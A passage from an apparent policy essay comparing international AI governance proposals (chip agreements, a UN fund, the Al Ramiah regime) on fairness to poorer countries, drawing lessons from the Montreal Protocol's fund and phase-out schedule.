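| Regime by Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not guaranteed, though regulators may get help | Yes | Possibly, if the UN convenes the council |
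| Belfield's chip agreement | No, countries must pass inspection before importing many chips | Yes | Possibly, if it copies the nuclear agency |
| UN fund and Africa AI Fund | Yes, if donors pay, and they require no restraint | They set no limits | Depends on who runs them |

None of the proposals meets all three conditions. The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues comes closest, because it could give poorer countries a vote and a schedule of payments without changing its basic design. Combining its limits with the UN fund, and paying for the fund with a charge on chips, would meet the conditions if poorer countries had seats on both bodies.

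Governments made a similar deal in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, when they agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries had to cut first, and poorer countries generally had about ten more years. In 1990 governments added a fund that pays poorer countries' agreed extra costs of complying. Its committee has seven members from richer countries and seven from poorer ones, and a vote passes only with a majority in each group. Every UN member eventually joined the treaty, partly because it also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it.

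The fund worked partly because manufacturers could switch to affordable substitutes. A refrigerator cooled by a different gas still keeps food cold, but nobody can supply an equally good substitute for a future model that a treaty forbids. Including the ten-year delay in an AI treaty would also be unsafe if one country could cause a catastrophe. A treaty that gave poorer countries no extra time would therefore need to give them more in other ways, such as money, use of existing models and a real say in when the limits could end.
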